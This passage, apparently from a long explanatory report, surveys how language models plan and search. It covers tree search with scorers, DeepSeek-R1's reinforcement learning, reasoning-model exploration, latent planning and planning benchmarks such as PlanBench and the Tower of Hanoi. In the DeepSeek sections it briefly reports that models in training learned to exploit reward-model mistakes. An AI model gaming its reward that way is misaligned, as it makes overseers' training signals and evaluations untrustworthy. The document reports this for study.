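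It is fairer to give GPT-4 a hundred attempts at each puzzle and count the puzzle as solved if any attempt is right, which is realistic here because a computer can easily check the arithmetic. That raised the chain-of-thought result to 49%. The tree search was still well ahead and generated fewer tokens (about 5,500 per puzzle against 6,700), but it cost more (74 cents against 47).

*Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) presents Reasoning via Planning, a method that uses one language model in two roles. On Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks in a given order, one prompt had Meta's LLaMA-33B judge possible moves, and another had it describe how the blocks would stand after a move. MCTS used these descriptions to look ahead. The method solved 64% of problems that took two to six steps, while the same model with a chain of thought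 solved almost none. However, the program helped the search by listing the legal moves and rewarding positions that met more of the goal's conditions.

Both of these methods used a prompted model for at least part of the scoring, and their trees were at most ten levels deep. Feng and colleagues replaced the prompt with a trained value function. They also copied AlphaZero's training loop, retraining the model on answers the search found. They reported better results than existing approaches on tasks ranging from logic problems to chess endgames, with models of up to 7 billion parameters.

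### DeepMind's board-game study

Google DeepMind took the idea further in board games. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.7-billion-parameter transformer with Gemini's architecture on text versions of chess, Chess960 (chess with a shuffled starting position), Connect Four and Hex games.

Given a position and a move, the model writes out the new position, lists the legal moves, and estimates the chance of winning after each. It therefore replaces both AlphaZero's network and the rules AlphaZero's programmers supplied. The researchers also trained it to output the move a strong engine would play, which let it turn winning positions into wins without the help from Stockfish that Ruoss and colleagues' transformer had needed.

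The model's chosen move was legal in 99.9% of positions from chess puzzles and in 99.6% of randomly generated positions unlike any in normal play. It also could not rely on memorized positions, since almost none of those it encountered between moves 20 and 50 had appeared in its training data.

In what the researchers call external search, an MCTS program calls this model for everything it needs to know about the game. The program turns the model's values into a policy that favours the best-looking moves but leaves every legal move a small probability. If the model returns garbled text, the program gives that branch a value of minus infinity and avoids it. This catches errors of format, though not a well-formed description of the wrong position. The chess ratings rose steadily with the number of simulations:

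| Simulations per move | Estimated chess rating | Gain over no search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2923 | – |
| 100 | 2988 | 65 |
| 250 | 3088 | 165 |
| 500 | 3131 | 208 |
| 1,000 | 3157 | 234 |
| 2,000 | 3209 | 286 |

Between 100 and 2,000 simulations, each doubling of the number of simulations added about 50 rating points. A few hundred simulations, roughly the number of positions that Hassabis thought a grandmaster considers, gave a large improvement. The absolute ratings are uncertain because Schultz and colleagues derived them from Stockfish's ratings in blitz chess, which the search versions would be too slow to play. But the versions with search also ranked higher in the researchers' own tournament, so the evidence for the gain does not depend on that conversion alone. Search also helped in the other three games, although in Hex a conventional game engine had to supply the rules because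 the model had not learned to track the board well enough.

For internal search, the researchers removed the MCTS program and trained the model to write out a search tree as text. The model first rates the moves in the current position. It then follows the best few to a set depth, rates the positions they lead to, and carries the values back to the start, assuming each side plays its best move. The model does all of this in a single answer, and the prompt sets the tree's depth and breadth.

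Playing strength increased with the length of the text, up to the largest trees tested, which were four moves wide and two deep. In one position, the model first preferred a move to d6. After looking one step further along its three leading candidates, it found that a capture on g6 was the only winning move. It produced a tree of the requested shape in 99.6% of 5,980 positions. The researchers ended these games once one side had a decisive advantage, because the training examples had not taught this version to win quickly. Its ratings are therefore not directly comparable with those for external search.

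A transformer trained on enough examples can carry out at least a small tree search by itself, which adds to the doubt over whether a language model needs a separate planner.

The study is also weaker evidence about chatbots than about games. The model learned only from game data and cannot hold a conversation. Its evaluations of positions came from strong game engines, which have no equivalent in most fields. Schultz and colleagues saw no fundamental obstacle to training a larger model on both games and ordinary language, but they called the design of a good value function for general conversation an open question.

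### Why DeepSeek dropped tree search

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning without a tree search. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025), which also appeared in *Nature* that September, reports that the team tried and abandoned Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) and process reward models.

The MCTS experiment was close to AlphaZero's design. The model divided its reasoning into marked steps, and a value model guided the search for answers to a set of questions. The questions and answers then became training data for both models, and the cycle was meant to repeat, with better models producing better searches.

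The first obstacle was the number of possible texts. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, which gives roughly 10¹⁵ sequences of ten moves, while a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens. Most of those are gibberish that the model would almost never write, but there are still far too many sensible ones to search. The researchers limited how far the program could expand each point in the tree, and found that the model could then get stuck with the best of a few poor options.

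The second obstacle was the difficulty of training an accurate enough value model. The value model guides every step of the search, so its errors affect everything the search produces. Without a value model that kept improving, the researchers could not reproduce the loop that had made AlphaGo successful.

Process reward models ran into related problems. In general reasoning, it is hard to say where one step ends, and harder to say whether an intermediate step is correct. Labels from other models were not always good enough, and human labels were too expensive to collect at scale. The model in training also learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes, and retraining the reward model to correct them complicated the process. DeepSeek instead rewarded R1 mainly for final answers that simple rules could check.

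These are failures of a training method. Guo and colleagues still accepted that MCTS can improve answers when a good value model already exists, and that process reward models can help rank finished answers or guide a search. Other researchers have kept trying to combine search with training. *DeepSearch* (2025), for example, uses a modified MCTS during reinforcement learning. It considers every node at the edge of the tree when choosing which to extend, instead of working down from the root each time.

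### How accurate the scorer must be

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, built an artificial scorer to test how accurate scoring must be for tree search to be useful. The scorer was given the right answer but reversed its score at random in a chosen share of cases. CodeLlama-13B, an open model from Meta, wrote short programs to solve school mathematics problems and to query databases. Tree search consistently did worse than best-of-N when the scorer's accuracy was 80% or lower, and began to do better only at about 90%.

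Tree search needs such an accurate scorer because errors compound across steps. Suppose a solution has eight steps, and at each one the program must choose between a right and a wrong continuation. If the scorer is right 90% of the time and the program never goes back, it makes all eight choices correctly only 43% of the time (0.9⁸). Best-of-N chooses only once, at the end. Keeping several branches open makes scoring errors less harmful, but it takes more computation and gives the scorer more chances to rate a wrong branch above a right one.

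The real scorers of early 2024 mostly fell short. GPT-4 Turbo rated a correct database query higher than an incorrect one about 76% of the time, although it reached 94% on the mathematics problems. On the harder set of database questions, GPT-3.5 improved from 64% to 89% when the researchers ran the programs, rejected those that crashed, and showed it the output of the rest. Even with this help, tree search was not significantly better than best-of-N with any real scorer they tried, and it took at least 10 to 20 times as long.

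Today's models are much better judges than GPT-3.5, so those accuracy figures are a poor guide to current systems. The need for a very accurate scorer is more lasting because it comes from how tree search works, though the accuracy required will vary by task.

A scorer trained for the purpose had similar problems. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from Alibaba's Qwen family with its own process reward model on 23 sets of problems in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*. Best-of-8 averaged 72.7%, against 71.9% for the best tree method and 71.2% for MCTS. The differences were not statistically significant, but the tree searches generated many more tokens. At least one of the eight sampled answers was correct 79.8% of the time, so a perfect scorer would have raised the best-of-8 average by about seven points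 without tree search.

Cinquin and colleagues traced the problem to the scorer's ratings of unfinished solutions. The correlation between the scorer's rating and a correct final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution but 0.37 ten steps earlier. A tree search depends on those early ratings, whereas best-of-8 can use ratings of complete solutions. The result comes from one small model and its scorer, and a better scorer might change it.

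Scorers have improved modestly. With the same Qwen model and scorer, *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that best-of-8 beat majority voting by an average of 1.4%. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) describes a newer scorer that does slightly better than Qwen's at choosing among finished answers, even though Qwen's had additional large-scale training on individual steps.

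### Tree search, sampling and longer reasoning

In theory, a tree search can find only what the model could also produce by repeated sampling. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) makes this point and says the benefit of search is efficiency, citing a nearly fourfold gain on the Game of 24.

The saving can be much larger in principle. Suppose a problem takes five steps, and the model has a one-in-ten chance of proposing the right one each time. Independent sampling needs about 100,000 complete attempts on average to get all five right. A tree search with a perfect scorer needs only about 50 proposals, because it can keep each correct step as soon as it appears. On a long problem, tree search can be practical where independent sampling is impossible. But almost all of the saving depends on the scorer identifying the right step.

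A model can instead use the same computation to reason for longer. Guo and colleagues compared R1 with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which does not reason at length, on 366 competition mathematics problems from 2024. R1 solved 61.8% using an average of 8,793 thinking tokens, while GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711 tokens. Majority voting over 16 GPT-4o answers used more tokens in total than one R1 answer but hardly improved GPT-4o's score. Guo and colleagues explained that separate samples cannot build on each other, whereas R1 can notice a mistake and try something else.

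This difference is large, but R1 and GPT-4o are different models, and DeepSeek had trained R1 specifically to solve such problems. Voting also helped R1 much more than it helped GPT-4o. On AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition, voting raised R1's score from 79.8% to 86.7%, which shows that long reasoning and outside sampling can work together. A perfect scorer choosing among 64 R1 answers would have reached 90.0%, so a better selection method could have added little.

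None of these studies compares a tree search with a longer chain of thought using the same reasoning model and equal computation, which would be the most direct test of whether the model needs an outside planner. Comparisons across studies are also difficult. *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, a survey from August 2026, still called for a standard way to report how much computation each method uses.

### When outside search pays

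A search program can only choose among the steps that the model proposes. Yao and colleagues showed how much this matters by dividing the work on the Game of 24 between GPT-4 and the weaker GPT-3.5. The search solved 64% of the puzzles when GPT-4 proposed steps and GPT-3.5 scored them, but only 31% when the roles were reversed. In small crosswords, by contrast, scoring was a weakness. GPT-4 sometimes rated correct but obscure words as impossible, so the program abandoned a branch that contained the solution.

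Tree search also helps little when the model already solves most of the problems. On a sample of school mathematics problems, GPT-4 solved 86% with a chain of thought and 90% with Tree of Thoughts. The extra computation is hard to justify for such a small gain. *Chain-in-Tree* (2025) proposes to reduce this computation by branching only where it seems necessary, which the program decides by asking a model or by checking whether several sampled steps agree.

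A tree search can beat best-of-N only if something can recognise a bad branch before it is finished. A test suite that runs only complete programs makes best-of-N very effective but gives a tree search no guidance on partial programs. Chen and colleagues saw this even with their perfect scorer. Every branch could score zero until the search found a correct program, which left it no basis for choosing between branches. A proof assistant is more helpful because it can reject an invalid step immediately, but it cannot identify which valid step brings a proof closer, so a learned value function has to estimate that.

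Games, mathematics and programming come closest to meeting these conditions, and DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve search for proofs and programs that a computer can check. In other fields, rough judgments can still support a very shallow search. In a writing task, Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 draft five plans and vote for the best, then write five passages from that plan and vote again. Members of the research team compared the results with ordinary chain-of-thought passages in 100 blind pairs. They preferred the search's passage in 41 pairs and the chain-of-thought passage in 21, and found the rest about equally coherent. The search used roughly five times as many tokens as chain-of-thought prompting.

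## Reasoning models and search inside the chain of thought

Reasoning models learn to explore possible solutions in writing through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. For each problem, the model writes many solutions and a checker marks them. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make successful solutions more likely and failed ones less likely.

### The update behind DeepSeek-R1

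DeepSeek used an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, which compares each solution with the others the model wrote for the same question. If the solutions earn rewards r₁, r₂ and so on, the advantage of solution i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The algorithm raises the probability of solutions with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. *DeepSeek-R1* gives a group size of 16. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the advantages come out as follows:

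| Correct solutions out of 16 | Advantage of each correct solution | Advantage of each wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

A rare success or a rare failure has a strong effect on the model. If all 16 solutions fail, the model learns nothing from the question. Two further terms keep training stable. One limits how much a single update can change a solution's probability, and the other penalizes the model for drifting too far from an earlier copy of itself.

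The algorithm gives every token in a solution the same advantage. If the model takes a wrong turn, notices it and still reaches the right answer, the algorithm reinforces the wrong turn along with the correction. This is crude, but it lets the model learn to backtrack without anyone grading individual steps.

The usual alternative, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network of similar size to predict from a partial solution how good the finished one will be. DeepSeek's researchers considered that prediction inherently difficult and used the group average instead. The average estimates how hard a question is for the model, but not how promising a partial solution is. AlphaZero's value network, by contrast, estimates how promising each position is.

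### R1-Zero's learning curve

DeepSeek first applied this method to a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without showing it any worked examples of long reasoning. DeepSeek rewarded the model, which it named R1-Zero, only for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between the required markers. R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million solutions over 10,400 training steps of 32 questions each. Its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% with majority voting over 16 answers.

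The solutions also grew longer, although the reward did not depend on length. R1-Zero increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, and at one stage its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. When the researchers doubled the length limit to 65,536 tokens late in training, both accuracy and length jumped.

R1-Zero may have picked up some of these habits from its pretraining data. DeepSeek's researchers acknowledged that the web pages in that data included many answers written by OpenAI's models, so they repeated the experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B, which predates the first public reasoning model. It reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Qwen's own instruction-tuned version. Copying from earlier reasoning models cannot explain that gain. But DeepSeek's early attempts with two other small models failed because their longer answers became repetitive without becoming more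 accurate, so the method needs a capable enough pretrained model.

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of readable examples, then alternated reinforcement learning with further fine-tuning. For general requests, where no simple rule can check the answer, the rewards came from networks trained to predict human preferences. DeepSeek used these rewards only in the last 400 training steps because the model learned to exploit them. Patel objected to Hassabis that ordinary language has no score like a win in Go, and that objection therefore also applies to this training.

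### OpenAI's o1 and what followed

OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) attributes o1's ability to large-scale reinforcement learning but gives no algorithm. Accuracy rose steadily with more computation, either in training or in thinking time. On AIME 2024, GPT-4o solved about one problem in ten, while o1 solved 74% with a single answer per problem. Voting over 64 answers raised this to 83%, and choosing among 1,000 answers with a learned scorer raised it to 93%.

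The last two figures were obtained with a simple search outside the model, which also helped in programming. OpenAI trained a version of o1 for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, which allows 50 submissions per problem. A selection program chose which of the model's many candidates to submit, and the entry scored 213 points. Submitting candidates at random would have averaged 156. The model had learned to reason without an external planner, but it still gained 57 points from a program that chose among its attempts.

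These scores are now out of date. The leading models of late 2026 routinely reason at length, and school competitions are too easy to show differences between them. In March 2026, Hassabis wrote that Google had moved Deep Think, its own system of this kind, on to open-ended problems in science and engineering.

### Gemini Deep Think and parallel thinking

Deep Think is a mode of Gemini that Google released to subscribers in August 2025. It is a faster variant of the model that reached gold-medal standard at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. According to Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app*, the model generates many ideas in parallel, considers them together, and can revise or combine them before answering. Google also developed reinforcement learning techniques that encourage the model to use the longer reasoning.

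TechTalks' *What to know about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think* (2025) quotes Jack Rae of Google DeepMind describing parallel chains of thought "that can integrate with each other". Majority voting cannot combine ideas in this way, so a useful lemma in one sample cannot fill a gap in another. InfoQ (2025) reports that Deep Think also had access to a curated corpus of high-quality solutions. It therefore did not have to discover every good pattern of reasoning on its own.

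Google's announcement doesn't give enough detail to tell whether Deep Think runs a search like AlphaGo's. It omits the number of parallel lines of reasoning, how ideas pass between them, and how the system picks the final answer. It mentions no tree or value function, but doesn't rule them out. OODA Loop's *Google rolls out Gemini Deep Think AI* calls Deep Think Google's first publicly available "multi-agent model", a term that Google's post doesn't use. Deep Think is a reasoning model if the network decides when to open and merge lines, but an outside search if a separate program starts the lines and selects among them.

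### Whether a chain of thought is a search

A model that checks an approach, abandons it and tries another is doing much of what a search does. R1 also does more work on harder problems. On competition mathematics, it used fewer than 7,000 thinking tokens for the simpler problems and more than 18,000 for the hardest.

A reasoning model has no separate record of which branches it has tried and how good each one looked, so it must find that information in the text so far. Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, argued that this makes its exploration unsystematic, and that the weakness is hard to see on easy problems.

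Their argument starts from a tree in which every path makes d two-way choices and m of the endings are solutions. A systematic search with enough time always finds one. Suppose instead that at each choice after the first, the model keeps the branch it needs with probability q. Its chance of finding at least one solution is then

1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m

With q = 0.95, the chances are:

| Choices on each path | One solution | Ten solutions |
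|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63% | more than 99.9% |
| 30 | 23% | 92% |
| 50 | 8% | 57% |

A model that overlooks one branch in twenty can therefore look perfect on short problems with many solutions and fail on longer ones.

Lu and colleagues then examined the reasoning of six models, including R1 and OpenAI's o3, on eight tasks with known procedures. They made the models write each step in a fixed format so that a program could check it. The models skipped parts of the problem, returned to the wrong point after a dead end, and repeated work. In a Game of 24, one model repeated the same loop 90 times until it ran out of tokens. When asked to list every distinct ordering of a set of items, all six models found a smaller share as the number of orderings grew, and the share fell faster for the smaller models.

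This is good evidence that the models of early 2025 were bad at keeping track of their work, but weaker evidence that they do not search. The study's definition of systematic exploration allows no unnecessary states, and AlphaZero would fail that test too, since it examines many positions that turn out to be unnecessary. A model with access to a computer could also list every ordering with a short program.

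### How far the written search affects the choice

A model might write out a search but not use it to choose its answer. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, using four-in-a-row on a 4-by-9 board. They chose the game partly because it probably appears much less often than chess in models' training data. After a tournament among 27 models, they took 9,696 chains of thought from the 14 models whose full reasoning they could read. They used GPT-5 to turn each chain into a tree of the moves the model had considered.

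Some of the results fit the view that this is a search. Models that wrote larger trees won more games, and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B won more often at high reasoning effort than at medium, with the same weights. But the trees were shallow. The deepest line in a tree averaged 1.0 to 3.5 moves, depending on the model, while an earlier study had estimated 4 to 6 for people. Models that considered more first moves did better, but looking further ahead made no significant difference once the researchers controlled for that.

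The researchers then tried to predict each model's chosen move from its tree, using two rules. The first carried values back from the deepest positions, assuming best play by both sides, as a chess engine would. The second scored only the position immediately after the model's own move. The second rule predicted better for every model. When only one rule was right, it was the second 1,236 times and the first 512 times.

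An experiment on three of the models confirmed this. The researchers deleted parts of the written reasoning and had the model choose again:

| Part of the reasoning removed, besides the final decision | Share of moves that changed |
|---|---|
| Everything about the chosen move | 32–60% |
| Everything about the largest rejected branch | 0–1.2% |
| Only the deeper lookahead on the chosen move | 2.5–4.5% |

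The written reasoning clearly affected the decision, but almost all of its effect came from the first look at each move, and the longer lines had little effect. The models were doing a wide, shallow search, comparing options side by side.

Chen, Li and colleagues suggest that this might be sensible if a model's picture of the board becomes unreliable several moves ahead. They studied only one game, and they could not include models whose makers hide the full chain of thought. The comparison with people is also indirect, because the human figure comes from a model fitted to people's moves. The result does not show that a transformer cannot use a deep search. DeepMind's board-game model carried values back through a written tree after training on examples of this. Rewarding only the final answer may not teach the skill well.

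### Planning that the model does not write down

A model can also plan inside the network, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it chose a rhyme before writing the line. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for calling this planning. The network must have an internal representation of a later word that causes it to write that word, and the same representation must also shape the words before it. For example, a model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" must already represent "accountant" to choose "an" over "a". Of the five Qwen-3 models whose internals they examined, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, chose "an" reliably. Switching off the features for the planned word made correct choices of "an" less likely, and strengthening those features often corrected mistakes.

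When writing rhyming couplets, the models often chose a rhyme in advance, but even the larger ones did not shape the rest of the line to lead up to it. Other researchers disagree about how large a model must be to plan ahead, probably because their tests differ. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that information about the coming rhyme gathered at the line break only in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models tested. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

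Experimental models that do their extra reasoning in internal states instead of written words do something closer to search. According to *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026), such models first explore a multiple-choice question by spreading probability over several answers, then favour one, and in 32% of cases switch to another. When the researchers made the wrong answers less plausible, the exploration phase was 54% shorter.

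These experiments cover a word, a line of verse or a choice among given answers, so they provide little evidence about plans with many dependent steps.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

One view is that reinforcement learning only makes a pretrained model's existing solutions more frequent, so the pretrained model could already do what reasoning models do, but unreliably. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) defended this view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

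An example shows why k matters. Suppose a pretrained model solves problem A in 5% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After reinforcement learning, it solves A in 60% of attempts but never solves B. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 3.5% to 30%. But with 256 attempts per problem, the pretrained model would almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained model would solve only A.

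Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, with models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the pretrained models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter pretrained model was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised success on a single attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, but success over 256 attempts fell.

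Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. The researchers read the pretrained model's reasoning on 25 of the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved, and found at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of them. Programming answers had to pass a full set of tests. The pretrained model also assigned high probability to its trained counterpart's solutions. By contrast, distillation, training a model on a stronger model's solutions, extended the range of problems a model could solve.

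The study left open whether much longer training would change the outcome, and several replies address this question. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports gains from prolonged training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned from R1's solutions: 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Yue and colleagues accept that average scores improve, so these gains alone do not answer their argument. A reply has to show that the trained model solves problems the original model fails even with many attempts.

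Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, cite the 2025 study ProRL as evidence that prolonged training can do this. They built an artificial test in which they knew everything the model had seen. They pretrained a small transformer on single steps that replace a string of letters with one letter, such as "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for reducing a long string to a given letter within 256 tokens. The harder problems needed more single steps than would fit in that limit.

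With 1,024 attempts, the pretrained model solved 17.5% of 80 test problems and none in the two hardest groups. After reinforcement learning, it solved problems from those groups within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine steps, such as turning "bae" directly into "a", and reused these combinations on new problems. A version trained only to imitate its own successes stopped improving earlier because it also copied invalid steps that happened to appear in successful answers. Reinforcement learning helps to remove such steps by assigning negative advantages to failed solutions.

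The researchers saw the same effect in Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, after teaching it to simplify logic circuits one step at a time. Before reinforcement learning, it rarely solved any problems too long to handle in single steps, even with 1,024 attempts at each. Afterward, with 16 attempts at each, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 on four levels of these problems. On 7 of 9 circuits, it also correctly applied a shortcut that it had never needed in training.

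This refutes the claim that reinforcement learning can never extend what a model can practically do. But these problems were hard because of the limit on length, which the model overcame by compressing steps it already knew. When the pretraining data contained the same steps but rarely in unbroken sequences, the model later found few shortcuts.

Two other studies found fewer new abilities after training. In *Select and Improve* (2026), researchers taught models to solve problems by working forwards, backwards or both. Reinforcement learning helped the model taught both methods choose the right one for each problem, but the models taught only one did not discover the other. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model began to solve after training. The original model could already solve all 29 within 64 attempts.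 In a longer run, 2,000 further training steps did raise accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, which the researchers considered a modest but real gain in reasoning.

The update rule helps reconcile these findings. A model cannot learn from a question on which all 16 solutions fail, so reinforcement learning has to start from something the model already does occasionally. Success on easier problems can then make each step more reliable, until a combination of steps that was too rare to appear becomes common enough to reinforce. Short training mostly improves reliability, while longer training on problems of suitably graded difficulty can also combine existing skills into new procedures. Greater reliability is valuable to users even without new procedures, because a solution that appears once in 256 attempts helps only if there is a way to identify it.

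### AlphaGo's method or a substitute for it

DeepMind interprets reasoning models as a continuation of the AlphaGo programme. Hassabis wrote in March 2026 that the latest Gemini models use some of the techniques pioneered with AlphaGo and AlphaZero to think and reason, and that Deep Think's Olympiad model took an approach inspired by AlphaGo. The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital also made the connection in *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, which presented o1 as the most general merger so far of language models with AlphaGo-style reinforcement learning.

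R1-Zero's training does resemble AlphaGo's. R1-Zero learned from human text and then from the results of its own attempts, much as AlphaGo learned from human games and then from self-play. R1-Zero's training can even be seen as a simple search, since the model generates 16 solutions, a checker picks out the good ones, and the weights are updated based on the result. AlphaZero's network learned from its searches in a similar way.

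The opposing interpretation is that a single model, trained at scale, learned to do what was expected to require a separate planner. DeepSeek's R1 is the best evidence for this. DeepSeek tried a tree search guided by a value function, the parts of AlphaGo that Hassabis and Legg had emphasized, and got its results after abandoning that approach. It concluded that it only had to give the model the right incentives, not teach it how to solve problems.

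The second interpretation fits R1 better, because R1 uses reinforcement learning, as AlphaGo did, but not AlphaGo's planner. That counts against Hassabis's bet on "additional planning search on top", at least as a requirement for strong reasoning in mathematics and programming. Such a planner could still help, since o1 gained 19 points on AIME when a scorer chose among its answers, and the four-in-a-row models made little use of their own deeper analysis. Deep Think could support either interpretation, depending on what controls its parallel lines of thought.

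## Finding long plans: the tests and their results

Making long plans is the easiest to test of the abilities that Hassabis and Legg found missing in language models. Researchers in automated planning state their problems in a formal language, so a short program can check whether a proposed plan works.

### A planning task and its validator

A formal planning task consists of a starting state, a list of actions and a goal. The state is a set of facts. Each action has conditions, which must hold before the planner can use it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. In Blocksworld, a robot hand moves one block at a time. Suppose a red block stands on a blue one, a yellow block stands on an orange one, and the goal is to have the orange block on the red one. Four actions are enough:

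| Action | Conditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Unstack yellow from orange | Yellow is on orange, nothing is on yellow, the hand is empty | The hand holds yellow, nothing is on orange |
| Put down yellow | The hand holds yellow | Yellow is on the table, the hand is empty |
| Pick up orange | Orange is on the table, nothing is on orange, the hand is empty | The hand holds orange |
| Stack orange on red | The hand holds orange, nothing is on red | Orange is on red, the hand is empty |

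A validator is a program that goes through a plan like this, checking that each action's conditions are met and then updating the state. It would reject a plan that began by picking up the orange block, because the yellow one is still on top of it. If every action is legal, the validator checks whether the final state meets the goal.

The example comes from *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), a collection of planning tests for language models. GPT-4's plan was valid but two actions longer than necessary, because it also moved the red block to the table. In most of the tests below, any valid plan counts as correct. Finding a shortest plan is usually much harder than finding a valid one.

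Classical planners, such as the widely used Fast Downward, solve these tasks by searching through possible states. They choose which states to explore first by estimating the distance to the goal, often by solving an easier version of the task in which actions never make a fact false. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, compared one such estimate with the true length of the shortest plan in three sets of problems, and found an average rank correlation of 0.93. Their problems needed at most 12 actions, so the figure may not hold for long plans. But it shows why classical planners are hard to beat. They have a good way to score states without any training, and the tree searches over ordinary text mostly lacked a good scorer.

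### GPT-4 and the case for outside checkers

PlanBench's 600 main Blocksworld problems are small, with three to five blocks and shortest plans of 2 to 16 actions. After seeing one solved example, GPT-4 found a valid plan for 34.3% of them, and the older InstructGPT-3 did so for 6.8%. GPT-4 also had trouble following a plan it was given. When asked what state a list of legal actions would produce, it was right 31.8% of the time.

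PlanBench includes disguised versions of the same problems, which replace the names of the blocks, facts and actions with misleading words or random strings. The disguise makes no difference to a classical planner, which uses only the actions' conditions and effects. GPT-4's success rate fell to 4.3% with misleading words, and was only 10% even when the prompt explained what each word stood for.

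Subbarao Kambhampati, whose group at Arizona State University built PlanBench, concluded that language models were recalling plans similar to ones in their training data. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) argued that such models cannot plan or check plans by themselves. One of its arguments was that a model spends the same time on each token however hard the question is, so it cannot be reasoning its way to the answer. The group also reported that GPT-4 did worse on puzzles like map colouring when it criticized its own solutions, because it sometimes rejected a correct solution and went on to a wrong one.

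Their remedy, LLM-Modulo, is a loop in which the model proposes a plan, outside critics check it, and the model revises it using their feedback. Some critics check formal validity, so any plan that passes them is correct as long as their formal description of the task is correct. The model can help write that description. The loop may not find a plan, since that depends on what the model proposes. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) cites earlier tests in which the loop solved 82% of a sample of Blocksworld problems.

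This is an independent version of the forecast by Hassabis and Legg. Both groups treated a language model as a rich source of knowledge that needed something else to deliberate with. Kambhampati's group had no system like AlphaGo to promote, although it did have its own framework. It also proposed a different remedy, using a checker with exact rules instead of a learned value function and a tree search. The argument about time per token applies only to a model that answers directly. A reasoning model can spend longer on a hard question by writing more tokens, although the group had found that just prompting older models to do so helped little.

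### A partial recovery with o1

Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati tested an early version of o1 within a week of its release in September 2024. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary Blocksworld problems, compared with 62.6% for the best earlier model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. When misleading words replaced the usual terms in the problems, o1 solved 52.8%, while no earlier model had reached 5%. When random strings replaced them, o1 solved 37.3%.

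o1 still struggled with long plans. On 110 undisguised problems with 6 to 20 blocks, whose shortest plans took 20 to 40 actions, it solved only 23.6%, and most of the ones it solved needed fewer than 28 actions. It was also poor at recognising when no plan exists. Given 100 impossible problems, it identified 27 as impossible and wrote a full plan for 54.

The classical planner Fast Downward solved all 600 ordinary problems in about a quarter of a second each on a personal computer. The o1 model took about 40 seconds per problem and cost $42 per hundred problems, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. Valmeekam and colleagues saw a large improvement in ability but little reason to use o1 where a classical planner was available.

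### The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), a paper from Apple, argued that reasoning models still had a basic limit. It tested models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on four kinds of puzzle, which were gradually made harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight. Claude was nearly perfect with five disks, but the models' accuracy collapsed at around seven or eight and fell to zero beyond that. Near the collapse, the models also wrote shorter chains of thought, although they were well below their output limit.

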